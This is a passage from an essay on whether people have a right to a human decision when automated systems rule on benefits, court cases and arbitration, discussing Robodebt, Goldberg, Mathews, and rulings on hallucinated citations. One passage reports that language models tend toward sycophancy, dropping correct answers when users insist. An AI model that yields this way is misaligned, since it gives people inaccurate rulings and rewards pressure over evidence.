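*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, examines four possible grounds for such a right. First, human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population. Second, they might better serve people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons. Third, machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual. Fourth, machine decisions might harm third parties. Huq found that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. He instead proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality.

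The benefits case gives his argument some support. The claimant could take part by uploading her receipts to a machine that would act on them, while a human official might leave her letter unopened. A right to a human therefore doesn't guarantee that her answer will be considered. A well-calibrated system wouldn't guarantee it either, because calibration describes performance over many cases, and a system with an excellent record could still be wrong about her £900.

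In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Adams-Prassl concludes that this right, in the form it takes in European data protection law, has failed at everything people wanted from it, including accurate decisions and the protection of dignity. Lawyers and engineers often call a person who takes part in each decision a "human in the loop". Adams-Prassl wants the law to rely less on that person and to involve humans before, after and above the loop as well. At the benefits agency, officials and claimants' groups might agree which payments count as wages before the system went live. A claimant might be able to take a ruling to a person afterwards. An auditor might look across thousands of rulings for patterns that no official could notice from a single file, such as expenses repeatedly being counted as wages.

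These are good reasons to doubt that a human should make every decision, but they don't rule out a narrower right to a human decision when a ruling condemns someone. An auditor who reads the figures six months later has not considered whether this claimant was dishonest.

### What courts have decided

Judges have mostly faced this question by accident, when a human's ruling turned out to contain law that did not exist. The fullest discussion comes from *FJL v TGO*, a case about school fees that three judges of the Gauteng High Court in Johannesburg decided on 31 July 2026. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge refused, and ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged that order too.

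Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers reported errors in the acting judge's judgment. Both sides agreed on 11 of them, although the table in the court's own judgment lists 12. Some citations led to unrelated cases, and some quotations included passages from other judgments. The acting judge had cited one authority, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs, but it did not exist. Both sides' lawyers agreed that the mother's barrister had not supplied any of the incorrect references.

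All three judges dismissed the father's appeal. Two thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that she thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case. But she made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself to the professional body responsible for him.

Opperman said that if she had been able to conclude that AI had produced the reasoning and that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that this infringed the father's right, under section 34 of the South African constitution, to have a court decide his dispute in a fair public hearing. Handing the decision to a machine would also have broken the acting judge's oath of office. The law firm Webber Wentzel, in *The right to a human judge*, believes this is the first time a South African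 judge has said that adjudication by machine would be unconstitutional. The statement doesn't bind other courts, because Opperman did not need it to decide the case. She had looked for reported cases from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had expressly left the outcome to generative AI, and found none.

What the father was owed for the errors is a separate question. Opperman considered the order afresh, using real law, and reached the same result. She also quoted a much stricter ruling that the Supreme Court of India had given four weeks earlier, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*. The Indian court held that a decision based on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they made no difference to the outcome, and sent the case back for a new decision. In Johannesburg, lawyers for both parents accepted that the acting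 judge's order was still valid.

The two approaches roughly match the two accounts of why procedure matters. On the instrumental account, the father has little to complain about once competent judges have confirmed the order. On the dignitary account, the Indian approach makes more sense, since a litigant whose judge relied on invented law has not had a proper judgment, even if he would have lost anyway. But the Indian approach can be harsh on the winner. Under it, the two children in the Johannesburg case would have waited longer to learn which school they would attend.

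The Quebec Superior Court came closer to the Indian view of an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose and agree to obey. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care home claimed about $1.2 million in back payments from a public health body. The governing agreement allowed 90 days for written notice of a dispute, but the notice came almost three years after the health body's final refusal. The arbitrator heard both sides for half a day and dismissed the claim as late.

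On 22 April 2026, a Quebec judge annulled an arbitral award whose reasons cited invented authorities. The court could not review whether the arbitrator was right, because under Quebec law even a surprising or legally weak award stands if the procedure was sound. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the arbitrator had cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that did not exist, along with a labour tribunal decision that did not support his point. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) instead describes every citation as hallucinated. Ziegler and Cyr (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, report the judge's finding that the invented cases were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, and that the arbitrator had in effect delegated the writing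 of his reasons to a third party.

The care home withdrew its original complaint that the arbitrator had denied it a hearing, but the idea seems to have influenced the case anyway. Barry Sookman's *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (2026) traces the ruling to the maxim that whoever decides must hear, because a litigant is truly heard only by the person who will decide the case. The parties' half day with the arbitrator was of little use if something else decided the case. The judge gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, as Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports. The care home may well lose again because of the same deadline, but this time the decision should come from someone who has thought about its case.

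The judge did not ban arbitrators from using AI. Mayer Brown summarises his position as allowing AI to assist with a decision but not to drive it. It is difficult to tell which has happened. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an award in 1999 as the trainee of a South African arbitrator. The losing company found out from the bill and claimed that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed, because the parties had agreed to an assistant. It said the question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

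That is a sensible test for AI as well, but it was easier to pass in Milo's case because the arbitrator told Milo what he thought of the dispute before Milo wrote the draft. A judge who asks an AI system for a draft may see its conclusion before she has reached her own.

Litigants also have little chance of proving that a judge delegated a decision. Webber Wentzel points out that South African judges deliberate in confidence, and that courts presume they keep their oaths unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Under guidance in England and Wales, judges generally need not describe their preparatory work, and under New Zealand's guidance they need not disclose using a chatbot. In Johannesburg, the errors came to light only because the father's lawyers checked the citations. A judge who delegated everything and then corrected the citations would probably never be caught. The press has reported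 that a draft South African policy would make judges disclose any material use of generative AI, which would at least give litigants something to challenge.

### Agreeing to a machine

In both cases, people expected a human to decide, but a human may not have done so. Someone who knowingly chooses a machine is in a different position. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads the civil courts of England and Wales, made consent central to his August 2026 lecture in Sydney, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*. He argued that no court should impose a machine-made decision on people who have not given fully informed consent.

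Vos thinks it is inevitable that machines will decide some cases in some places. If their rulings prove at least as reliable as human ones, he expects many litigants to prefer a free or cheap answer in minutes to waiting months or years for a judge. He suggests that machines could start with calculations such as damages for personal injury. But the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos thinks an AI can probably never be one, although he says that others disagree. He also believes the right to a human judge is so entrenched that only legislation could remove it.

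The best-developed example of consent comes from the American Arbitration Association and its international branch. On 3 November 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025) announced that its AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. It is open only to low-value cases without complex issues, and Vos was unsure whether the value limit was $25,000 or $50,000. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, then refined it with examples labelled by experts.

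Both parties must opt in; otherwise, a human arbitrator takes the case. The system summarises the parties' documents and claims, and the parties check the summary and comment on it. The system then assesses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any changes and issues the final award. A similar check would probably have caught the error in the benefits case.

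Akin Gump reports that the association expects the AI arbitrator to take 30 to 45 days on a typical case, instead of 60 to 75. That would be a reduction of about 44% between the midpoints, although trials reportedly showed an improvement of only 20% to 25%. Costs in the trials fell by at least 35%. It is unclear how many disputes have gone through the system since its launch. In August 2026, Vos was still waiting to see how popular such arrangements would become.

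The AI arbitrator shows what good consent could look like, but it isn't much of a test of machines that rule alone, because a human issues every award. Even with consent, an award may not be enforceable everywhere. Akin Gump warns that a losing party could resist enforcement abroad under the New York Convention, the treaty by which courts enforce foreign awards. The party could argue that the award was not "made by arbitrators", or that enforcing it would be against public policy. Having a human sign the award reduces this risk but may not remove it.

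Two construction firms can compare the options and take legal advice, but a benefit claimant usually can't. Pasquale imagines a state that offers people on disability benefits an extra $20 a month if they let it search their social media accounts for signs that they are fit to work. If a machine learning program decides that they are, their benefits end and they have no appeal.

Some libertarians would say that the right to give up one's rights is among the most important, and that the state should let claimants take the money. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to enforce the deal. He argues that in all but trivial or routine cases, due process includes a chance to explain oneself, a human decision-maker, an explanation of the decision and an appeal. He admits that no highest court has ruled on whether the decision-maker must be human. But the US Supreme Court held in *Loudermill* (1985)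 that a government can't grant people an entitlement and reserve the power to take it away without a fair process. Pasquale fears that states could use side deals like this one to get around that rule.

Some claimants might do well out of the deal. Suppose the invented agency offered its claimants £20 a month, or £240 a year, to accept machine rulings without appeal. If the system wrongly stopped one claimant's payments in every hundred each year for eight weeks, at a cost of £760, the average loss would be £7.60 a year. A claimant who could absorb a £760 loss might sensibly accept. One who lives from week to week would find it hardest to turn down the £20, but eight weeks without money could mean losing her home, and the 38 months of bonuses needed to recover the £760 would come too late.

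Claimants might misunderstand the deal, but it would be a problem even if they understood it, because the state controls both the benefit they need and the terms on which they can keep it, and they can't get it from another state. The ban on appeals makes this much worse. If the agency offered a quick machine ruling, with a free human decision for anyone who asked for one before or after, a claimant would give up very little by agreeing. Pasquale's objection to the original deal is persuasive, but he might not need to object to this one.

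People who use online platforms are somewhere between the construction firms and the claimant. Vos reports that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention, and he takes this as a sign that people happily accept some machine-made decisions. People certainly put up with these decisions, but accepting a platform's terms is not the fully informed consent that Vos demands of courts, since hardly anyone reads the terms and nobody can negotiate them. This probably doesn't matter for a buyer in a dispute over a £20 kettle, because she risks little and can shop elsewhere. A trader who earns her living on one platform has much more to lose if a machine closes her account, and she may have nowhere else to go, so her agreement to the terms is very weak evidence that she accepts being judged by a machine.

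### Questions to settle before a machine rules

An agency considering letting a machine rule should first split the ruling into parts, because the arguments for a human judge don't apply equally to all of them. In the benefits case, a machine can do the multiplication, but sorting wages from expenses sometimes takes facts that aren't in the file. Having a fellow citizen decide matters most for the eight-week stop, and that person can also consider whether to show mercy.

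The agency also has to find out who the law authorises to decide. If a statute gives an official the power to stop benefits, the agency should not assume that she can delegate that power to a program, or that putting her name on the letter satisfies the statute.

The agency then needs evidence that the system works for people like the claimant. Pasquale describes a program in Michigan that charged more than 40,000 people over benefit payments and billed them for about five times what they had received. Of those charges, 93% turned out to be wrong. A system can also be accurate overall but often wrong about one group. Suppose the agency's system gets 98% of 10,000 rulings right, which leaves 200 errors. If 160 of those errors fall on the 400 claimants whose employers repay their expenses, the system rules wrongly on 40% of them. The agency should also measure how often its own officials make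 the same mistake, since a human who does no better is a poor safeguard.

If the agency relies on consent, it should ask what happens to a claimant who refuses. Suppose she can have a human decision, but it takes six weeks and her payments stop while she waits. Asking for a human would cost her £570, and most people in her position would accept the machine's ruling whatever they thought of it. For her choice to be free, the agency would have to keep paying her until an official had decided, and make sure nobody held her refusal against her.

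The agency in the example asked none of these questions. It could reasonably let the system calculate a debt from wages that a claimant agrees she received, and refer disputed payments to an official. The eight-week stop should wait until an official has looked into why the claimant left her wages off the form.

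## Notice and a hearing

The person affected by a ruling should have a chance to respond before it is made, whether by a human or an AI system. In the benefits case, one question to the claimant about their employer's payments would probably have been enough to get the debt right.

### The parts of a hearing

A hearing begins with notice, which means telling the person what the decision-maker believes and what the evidence is. Suppose the £2,600 reached the claimant in seven payments, four of £425 in wages and three of £300 in expenses. If the agency wrote only that she had £2,600 of undeclared income, she would have to guess which payments it meant. A list of the seven payments would let her see that the three of £300 were reimbursements from her employer for train fares.

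Under English law, officials who invite someone to put her case must give her the "gist" of the factors that count against her, though not a full list (Sales 2024, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*). Sales wants courts to enforce this duty for automated decisions too, because the person affected may have information that would change the system's result. The duty is hard to meet if nobody at the agency knows which factors the system relied on.

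The claimant then needs time and the means to answer. A week may be long enough to find a recent receipt, but not to get records from an employer that has gone out of business. She may also need a translator, help with writing, or money to live on while she waits.

Next, someone or something has to consider her answer. English courts allow an authority to apply a general policy as long as it doesn't refuse to listen to people who say their case is different. An agency that invited replies but never read them would be refusing to listen.

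Finally, it must still be possible to change the ruling. Conticelli asks whether the message her restaurant owner received on the platform's last page was a final decision or a preliminary one. This matters because a preliminary refusal can serve as notice. If the page had given a reason and let the owner reply before the refusal took effect, the same automated finding could have been the start of a hearing.

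### A hearing before the money stops

The leading American case on hearings for benefit claimants is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New Yorkers sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without first giving them a hearing. One, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments because he refused treatment for drug addiction, though he said he didn't use drugs. His payments resumed the day after he filed his complaint, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had found out whether he was telling the truth.

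After the suits began, the city adopted a new procedure. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility had to discuss it with her. If the caseworker and a supervisor still had doubts, they sent her a letter with their reasons, and she had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the decision. She could send this official a written statement but could not meet him. If he agreed with his colleagues, her payments stopped at once, and she could have a full hearing in person only after that. The rules required a decision within 22 working days of her request for a hearing, but the Court heard that officials didn't keep to that limit.

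The Court found nothing wrong with the letter or the talk with the caseworker, and it declined to say that seven days' notice was always too short. But it objected that the recipient couldn't speak to the person who decided. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, thought a written statement was a poor substitute. Most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't afford help. A recipient who speaks to an official can also adjust what she says as she learns which points he cares about, which she can't do in a letter. Officials can't easily judge a writer's honesty from a letter, either. Nor could the recipient safely rely on the caseworker to speak for her, since he had usually gathered the evidence against her.

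The hearing had to come before the benefits stopped because a person on welfare may have nothing else to live on. Someone who has to find money for food and rent is also less able to fight a bureaucracy. In other settings, American courts have let officials act first and hold the hearing later, for instance when they seize food unfit to eat.

The majority required a hearing, not a trial. The recipient could question witnesses and bring a lawyer, but the state didn't have to provide one. The official deciding the case had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the decision under review. He had to rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and to state his reasons, though not in a full opinion.

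Justice Hugo Black dissented. More than nine million Americans were receiving public assistance, and he had no doubt that some were not entitled to it. Under the majority's ruling, the government would have to keep paying people even when officials were convinced it owed them nothing, and many of them would have no property to recover the money from. The majority accepted that these payments were probably lost for good, but thought the state could limit the cost by holding prompt hearings.

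### The three factors in *Mathews*

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court ruled that officials could end disability benefits without first holding the same kind of hearing. A state agency had sent Eldridge a questionnaire about his health and later told him it had provisionally decided that he was no longer disabled. He wrote back that he still was. The agency ended his benefits anyway, and he argued that it should have heard him in person first.

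To decide what procedure the constitution requires, the Court said, judges should consider three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce the risk
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would cost.

Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits didn't depend on poverty, so the Court thought people who lost them were likely to be less desperate than welfare recipients. The evidence was mostly medical reports, which doctors can convey well in writing. The questionnaire told people what information mattered, and their representatives could read the whole file. Hearings would cost money, and so would paying people who were no longer eligible while they waited for one. The Court pointed out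 that this money might be taken from people who deserved benefits.

The two sides disagreed about how often the agencies made mistakes. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among people who had appealed after a first reconsideration. The Court preferred to count everyone who had lost benefits, whether or not they appealed, which gave a rate of 12.2%. About three-quarters of those reversals happened at the reconsideration stage, which typically took two months. Without them, the rate was 3.3%.

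Both of the lower figures count every decision that wasn't appealed as correct. That seems optimistic, since people who are ill and short of money may give up on a good case. An agency that estimated an AI system's accuracy from successful appeals would have the same problem.

Brennan dissented. He thought it speculative to say that losing disability benefits would do only limited harm. After Eldridge's payments stopped, his family's home was foreclosed on and their furniture was repossessed, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

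The Court also said that procedures should suit typical cases, not rare exceptions. This is practical for administrators, but it disadvantages someone like the benefits claimant, whose employer pays her expenses into the same account as her wages.

### What a hearing would be worth in the benefits case

The benefits claimant's case partly resembles both American cases. She depends on her £95 a week, as the welfare recipients in New York depended on their benefits. Documents can usually settle whether a £300 payment was for train fares, as they could settle the question in Eldridge's case. But to determine whether she hid her wages or honestly forgot to declare them, an official has to decide whether to believe her.

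Suppose that 5% of the agency's rulings overcharge someone by £495, and that a hearing would catch every such error. Hearings would then save an average of £24.75 a case. On cost alone, a £60 interview would not be justified, but a £2 written exchange with an AI system would be, even if it caught only one error in twelve.

But the £24.75 doesn't include the eight-week stop. If 5% of the stops were also unjustified, and interviews prevented them, the agency could add 5% of £760, or £38. The total would then be £62.75, just enough to justify the interview. The calculation also assumes that a pound wrongly taken from a claimant is no worse than a pound spent by the agency. If it were two and a half times as bad, the interview would be justified even without counting the stops.

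The result also depends on how many people ask for an interview. In *Goldberg*, the US Supreme Court required a hearing only for recipients who asked for one, and the city's welfare commissioner argued that most people accepted the decision to end their aid. If one in five of the agency's claimants asked, interviews would cost an average of £12 a case. They would pay for themselves if the claimants who asked included about half of the people whom the system had overcharged. The share might be lower, because the people who understood the letter least could also be the least likely to reply.

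A cheap exchange with an AI system makes an interview harder to justify. If the exchange caught 60% of the errors, interviews could save at most another £9.90 per debt case. An agency that considered only costs would probably conclude that it should not offer interviews with an official for debts of this size.

The Court in *Mathews* said that financial cost alone should not settle the matter. It is less clear what would outweigh the cost, because the second factor values a hearing only for preventing errors. Under that factor, a hearing has no value if the claimant owes exactly what the system found, as 95 in every 100 do in this example. The dignitary account would still require a hearing in those cases.

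### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of a government automating debt claims without a proper hearing. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover welfare overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA. The scheme relied on a simple calculation called income averaging, which Sales would not call AI.

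Recipients reported their earnings while on benefits, and their earnings in a fortnight affected their payment for that fortnight. The department divided a person's income for the whole tax year evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. It then based her debt on the difference, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains.

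Suppose a student claimed benefits for 13 fortnights while she studied and earned nothing. She then came off benefits and earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She reported all her income correctly. It came to A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight, so the calculation would make it look as if she had hidden A$500 in every fortnight she claimed. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$150 a fortnight, she would appear to owe A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 altogether, when she actually owed nothing.

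Peter Whiteford writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That was unlikely to be true of many people without standard full-time jobs. Students were especially exposed, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the later Royal Commission, told ANU Reporter that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that" at the time he warned about averaging in 2017.

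The department could reasonably have used the average as a reason to ask the student which months she worked, and her answer would have cleared the matter up. Instead, it treated the average as proof of a debt unless the recipient could show otherwise. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, describes how people had to disprove debts with old payslips, even though the department had the power to demand those records itself.

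Recipients could reply, which looked like a hearing, but many lacked the means to answer. In a passage reproduced by the lobby group Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of making people establish what they had earned as long as five years earlier. Nobody had given them any reason to expect this when they declared their income. The department had also shifted the burden of proof, the duty to prove a disputed claim, onto recipients. Normally, whoever claims to be owed money has to prove it. Under Robodebt, a former student who had lost her payslips could owe money simply because neither side knew what she had earned in a particular fortnight.

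By the end of 2016, the scheme was under heavy public criticism. In 2018, the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, again questioned whether averaging was legal, and the Commission found that officials had evaded the question. The government carried on until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. In 2020, it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, as APO's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records.

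The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations in its July 2023 report. The first was that the benefits agency should design its processes around the people it serves and avoid language that adds to the shame of receiving support. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian prime minister, Albanese, quotes the Commission's central finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission said the scheme made many people feel like criminals and traumatised them on the off-chance that they owed something, and linked it to at least three suicides.

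According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the scheme "recovered" A$1.76 billion, but that is more likely what the department demanded than what people paid. The same article divides the 2020 settlement into more than A$720 million for debts the government had claimed unlawfully, A$400 million for unlawful demands, and A$112 million in compensation. The compensation comes to A$280 for each of 400,000 people.

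The victims went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. The government then agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the courts' approval. TRT World puts the total for repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. Some of that was people's own money being refunded, but the total is still more than the scheme had demanded. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covers its investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

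A more sophisticated system might have detected that students often work only in the holidays. It would still have had to estimate which fortnights a particular student worked, when she could have provided that information herself.

### Whether a language model can hear someone

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write. A system built on one could meet some of Brennan's objections to written submissions. A claimant could use her own language, at any hour, and write as much as she liked. If she found writing difficult, she could answer short questions one at a time. The system's follow-up questions would also help her see which points mattered, so she could adjust her answers as she would in a conversation. Sales hopes AI could make government more responsive in this way, by putting people "into a conversation with the administration".

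Such a system may have more trouble meeting some of the other requirements in *Goldberg*. The Court wanted a decision-maker who had taken no part in the original finding. If the model that counted the train fares as wages also read the claimant's reply, it might make the same mistake twice, and a second copy of the model would probably do no better. The agency would come closer to what the Court wanted if it gave her reply to an official, or at least to a different model that wasn't given the first one's conclusion.

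The Court also cared whether the decision-maker could tell if someone was honest. Linna and Linna argue that language models struggle to judge whether everyday facts are true. Neither more training on legal texts nor searching a legal database will help a model work out whether someone was in a particular place at a particular time. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often models get such questions wrong. But the point applies to the benefits case, where the law on expenses is simple and the hard part is finding out what three payments were for.

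They also warn that a system could get the burden of proof wrong when the evidence is weak. Suppose the agency's system thinks it 55% likely that the £300 payments were wages. The agency wins if it only has to show that this is more likely than not, but loses on the same evidence if it needs clear proof. A system that simply chose the more likely account would apply the first standard even where the law required the second.

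The agency can test whether a claimant's answer affects the ruling, whatever goes on inside the system. The ruling should change when she supplies a fact that matters under the rules, and stay the same when she supplies one that doesn't. English courts already hold officials to a similar standard, requiring them to take account of relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones. Sales describes a case in which a Home Secretary broke this rule by taking account of newspaper campaigns when he decided how long two children who had committed murder should spend in custody.

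Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy, and a model may abandon a correct answer because a user insists that it is wrong. A claimant who kept writing "I don't owe this" might then do better than one who politely accepted a mistaken finding. Changing the order of arguments or rewording a question without changing its meaning can also affect a model's answer.

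Models can also miss information, especially in long files. If a claimant uploads 80 pages of bank statements, the model might overlook the one receipt that would have helped her, so being able to send as much as she likes isn't always an advantage. The size of all these effects depends on the model and its instructions, and can change with each new version, so an agency would learn little about its own system from results for a different one.

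Human decision-makers have comparable faults. In *Goldberg*, the lower court worried about "honest error or irritable misjudgment" by welfare officials. A 2011 study of the 15 most active judges in one US Social Security office found that some granted fewer than 10% of disability claims while others granted more than 90%. Differences in the cases they received may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it, so for many claimants, which judge they got may have mattered more than anything they said.

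An AI system is easier to test than a human official. An official who gets the same file twice, with one fact changed, might well remember the first version. An agency can give an AI system thousands of versions of the same file, as long as the system keeps no memory between them.

Sales thinks an oral hearing is valuable partly because the person experiences being listened to by a fellow human being, who can acknowledge what she is going through. This can affect how fair she thinks the procedure was, but Sales also connects it with her dignity. A system could pass tests of whether its rulings respond to evidence without giving a claimant that experience.

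### Changing one fact at a time

The agency could take a closed file in which officials have established the facts and give it to the system again, first with one material fact changed and then with only the tone changed. The versions of the claimant's file might look like this.

| Change to the file | Result the system should reach |
|---|---|
| None | £1,430 |
| She proves that all three £300 payments were expenses | £935 |
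| She proves this for only one of them | £1,265 |
| She sends the same proof on page 70 of an 80-page upload | £935 |
| She says they were expenses but has no proof | No final figure until the agency has asked her employer |
| She adds nothing new but writes angrily | £1,430 |
| She adds nothing new but writes with many spelling mistakes | £1,430 |

The third version tests whether a system has learned to cut the debt to £935 whenever it sees a receipt, without checking what the receipt covers. The fifth version checks for the mistake at the centre of Robodebt. The claimant may have lost her paperwork, but the agency can still ask her employer for the records.

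Suppose the agency runs 200 files through the test. When it adds genuine proof of expenses, the system reaches the right debt in 188 of them. In the other 12 (6%), the proof either has no effect or changes the debt to the wrong amount. When the agency changes only the tone, 10 rulings (5%) change.

Before blaming the tone, the agency should resubmit the files unchanged, since many language models don't always give the same answer to the same input. If six rulings change anyway, tone may account for only four of the ten, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The agency would need more files, or several runs of each, to find out. It should also check who gains from the changed rulings. If angry letters tend to reduce debts, claimants are paying more for staying polite. If spelling mistakes tend to increase debts, the system is penalising the people Brennan was worried about.

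Tone sometimes matters. A letter may suggest that the writer is suicidal, or that she hasn't understood what the agency says she did. This wouldn't change the amount she owes, but the agency should contact her before it tries to collect.

The agency also has to decide which facts are material, and it will test only the ones it thinks of. Sales points out that someone may always raise a relevant factor that nobody trained the system to handle, and that officials must not refuse to consider it. For example, the claimant's employer might have paid her sister's wages into her account by mistake. A system that handled every receipt correctly might still have no way to deal with that.

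Even simple rulings can go wrong like this. Conticelli reports that laws in some Spanish regions, including Catalonia and Andalusia, seem to let an authority fully automate only decisions that involve no discretion. The decision on the claimant's debt might well qualify, but the agency still got it wrong. If a claimant gives a kind of answer that the agency hasn't tested, the system should pass it to an official, and the agency shouldn't collect the debt until the official has dealt with it.

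## Setting a measure that fits the case

Suppose the agency hears the claimant, accepts that £900 of the money was expenses, and corrects her debt to £935. She might now agree with every fact in the ruling and still object that losing another £760 is too much.

### Two tests called proportionality

Lawyers and philosophers use the word "proportionality" for two tests. One, from the theory of punishment, compares how severe a penalty is with how serious the wrong was. Von Hirsch's minimal version, ordinal proportionality, requires only that worse crimes get heavier punishments and equally serious crimes get equally heavy ones.

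Ryberg (2023) points out in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* that it is not enough to punish worse crimes more severely. A country could meet that test while imprisoning petty thieves for 25 years, as long as it punished everyone who did worse even more severely. A country that fined murderers $100 would also pass if it fined everyone else less. A full theory must therefore also specify how severe the penalty for a particular wrong should be. Some theorists rank crimes by gravity and punishments by severity, then pair the gravest crime with the severest punishment and the least grave with the mildest. Von Hirsch thinks prison terms should seldom exceed five years, even for the most serious crimes.

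The public law test starts from the aim of a measure. If a court accepts the aim as legitimate, it asks whether the measure can serve that aim, whether a gentler measure would serve it about as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden on the person. The test applies even when nobody has done anything wrong. If officials close a restaurant during an epidemic, its owner deserves no penalty, so she cannot use the penal test to challenge the closure. She can still ask whether shorter opening hours would have been enough.

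A measure can protect people without being deserved, or the reverse. A year in prison for fare-dodging might be an excellent deterrent, but no fare-dodger deserves it. A claimant who lied about her wages and is now dying may deserve a penalty, though it would no longer protect anyone.

### The eight-week stop

The agency stops payments for eight weeks, however much the claimant owes. The £760 she loses is about 15 times a debt of £50, but 81% of a debt of £935. The rule fails even the minimal penal test, because people who did very different things lose the same amount. The loss is also the same regardless of blame, so someone who misread the form loses as much as someone who lied on it.

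Under the public-law test, the result depends on what the stop is for. The agency would probably say that it deters people from hiding wages, since the £760 doesn't reduce the debt and so can't be a way to recover the agency's money. Suppose the agency catches one in four people who hide wages. To deter someone who thinks only about money, the debt and the penalty together would have to be four times what she stood to gain. For a £50 debt, the penalty would have to be £150, so the stop is about five times as harsh as it needs to be. For a £935 debt, it would have to be £2,805, far more than the stop takes. But a penalty that large could ruin someone who lives on £95 a week, which is why courts also ask whether a measure's benefits justify the harm to her.

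Better detection weakens the case for harsh penalties. If an AI system caught three in four people who hid wages, a penalty of one-third of the debt would be enough to deter the same person.

The agency could instead have an official find out why the claimant left out her wages, and set the penalty as a share of the debt. The penalty would be zero for an honest mistake, 10% for carelessness and 40% for deliberate concealment.

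| Debt | Eight-week stop | Penalty for carelessness | Penalty for concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £760 | £5 | £20 |
| £935 | £760 | £93.50 | £374 |
| £5,000 | £760 | £500 | £2,000 |

The agency could also limit deductions to £19 a week, a fifth of her payment. The £374 penalty would then take 20 weeks to collect, on top of about 50 weeks for the debt itself, but she would always have £76 a week to live on.

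Neither test can show that 40% is right and 30% is wrong. The largest penalty in the table would take two years to collect at £19 a week, so the agency might want an upper limit. Under a graded scale, an error in the debt also causes an error in the penalty. If the agency had kept the mistaken figure of £1,430, a careless claimant would have paid a penalty of £143 instead of £93.50. Even so, the scale avoids taking £760 from someone who owes £50.

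### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For years, the Netherlands applied a rule much harsher than the eight-week stop. The tax office paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and settled the exact sum later. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves and prove it. If they couldn't account for the full cost, the tax office reclaimed the whole year's allowance, an approach known as "all or nothing".

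Suppose a parent's childcare cost €12,000 in a year, the allowance covered €10,000 of it, and she could prove only €11,700 in payments. She was €300 short, or 2.5% of the cost. A proportionate rule would take back 2.5% of the allowance, which is €250, but under the all-or-nothing rule she owed the full €10,000.

Officials made the rule worse by how they enforced it. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), gangs had claimed Dutch allowances in the names of Bulgarians who did not live in the Netherlands, and the outcry helped push the tax office towards a harder line on suspected fraud by people who were not Dutch. An anti-fraud team treated the customers of suspect childcare agencies as suspects too. Officials refused the usual payment plan to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence.

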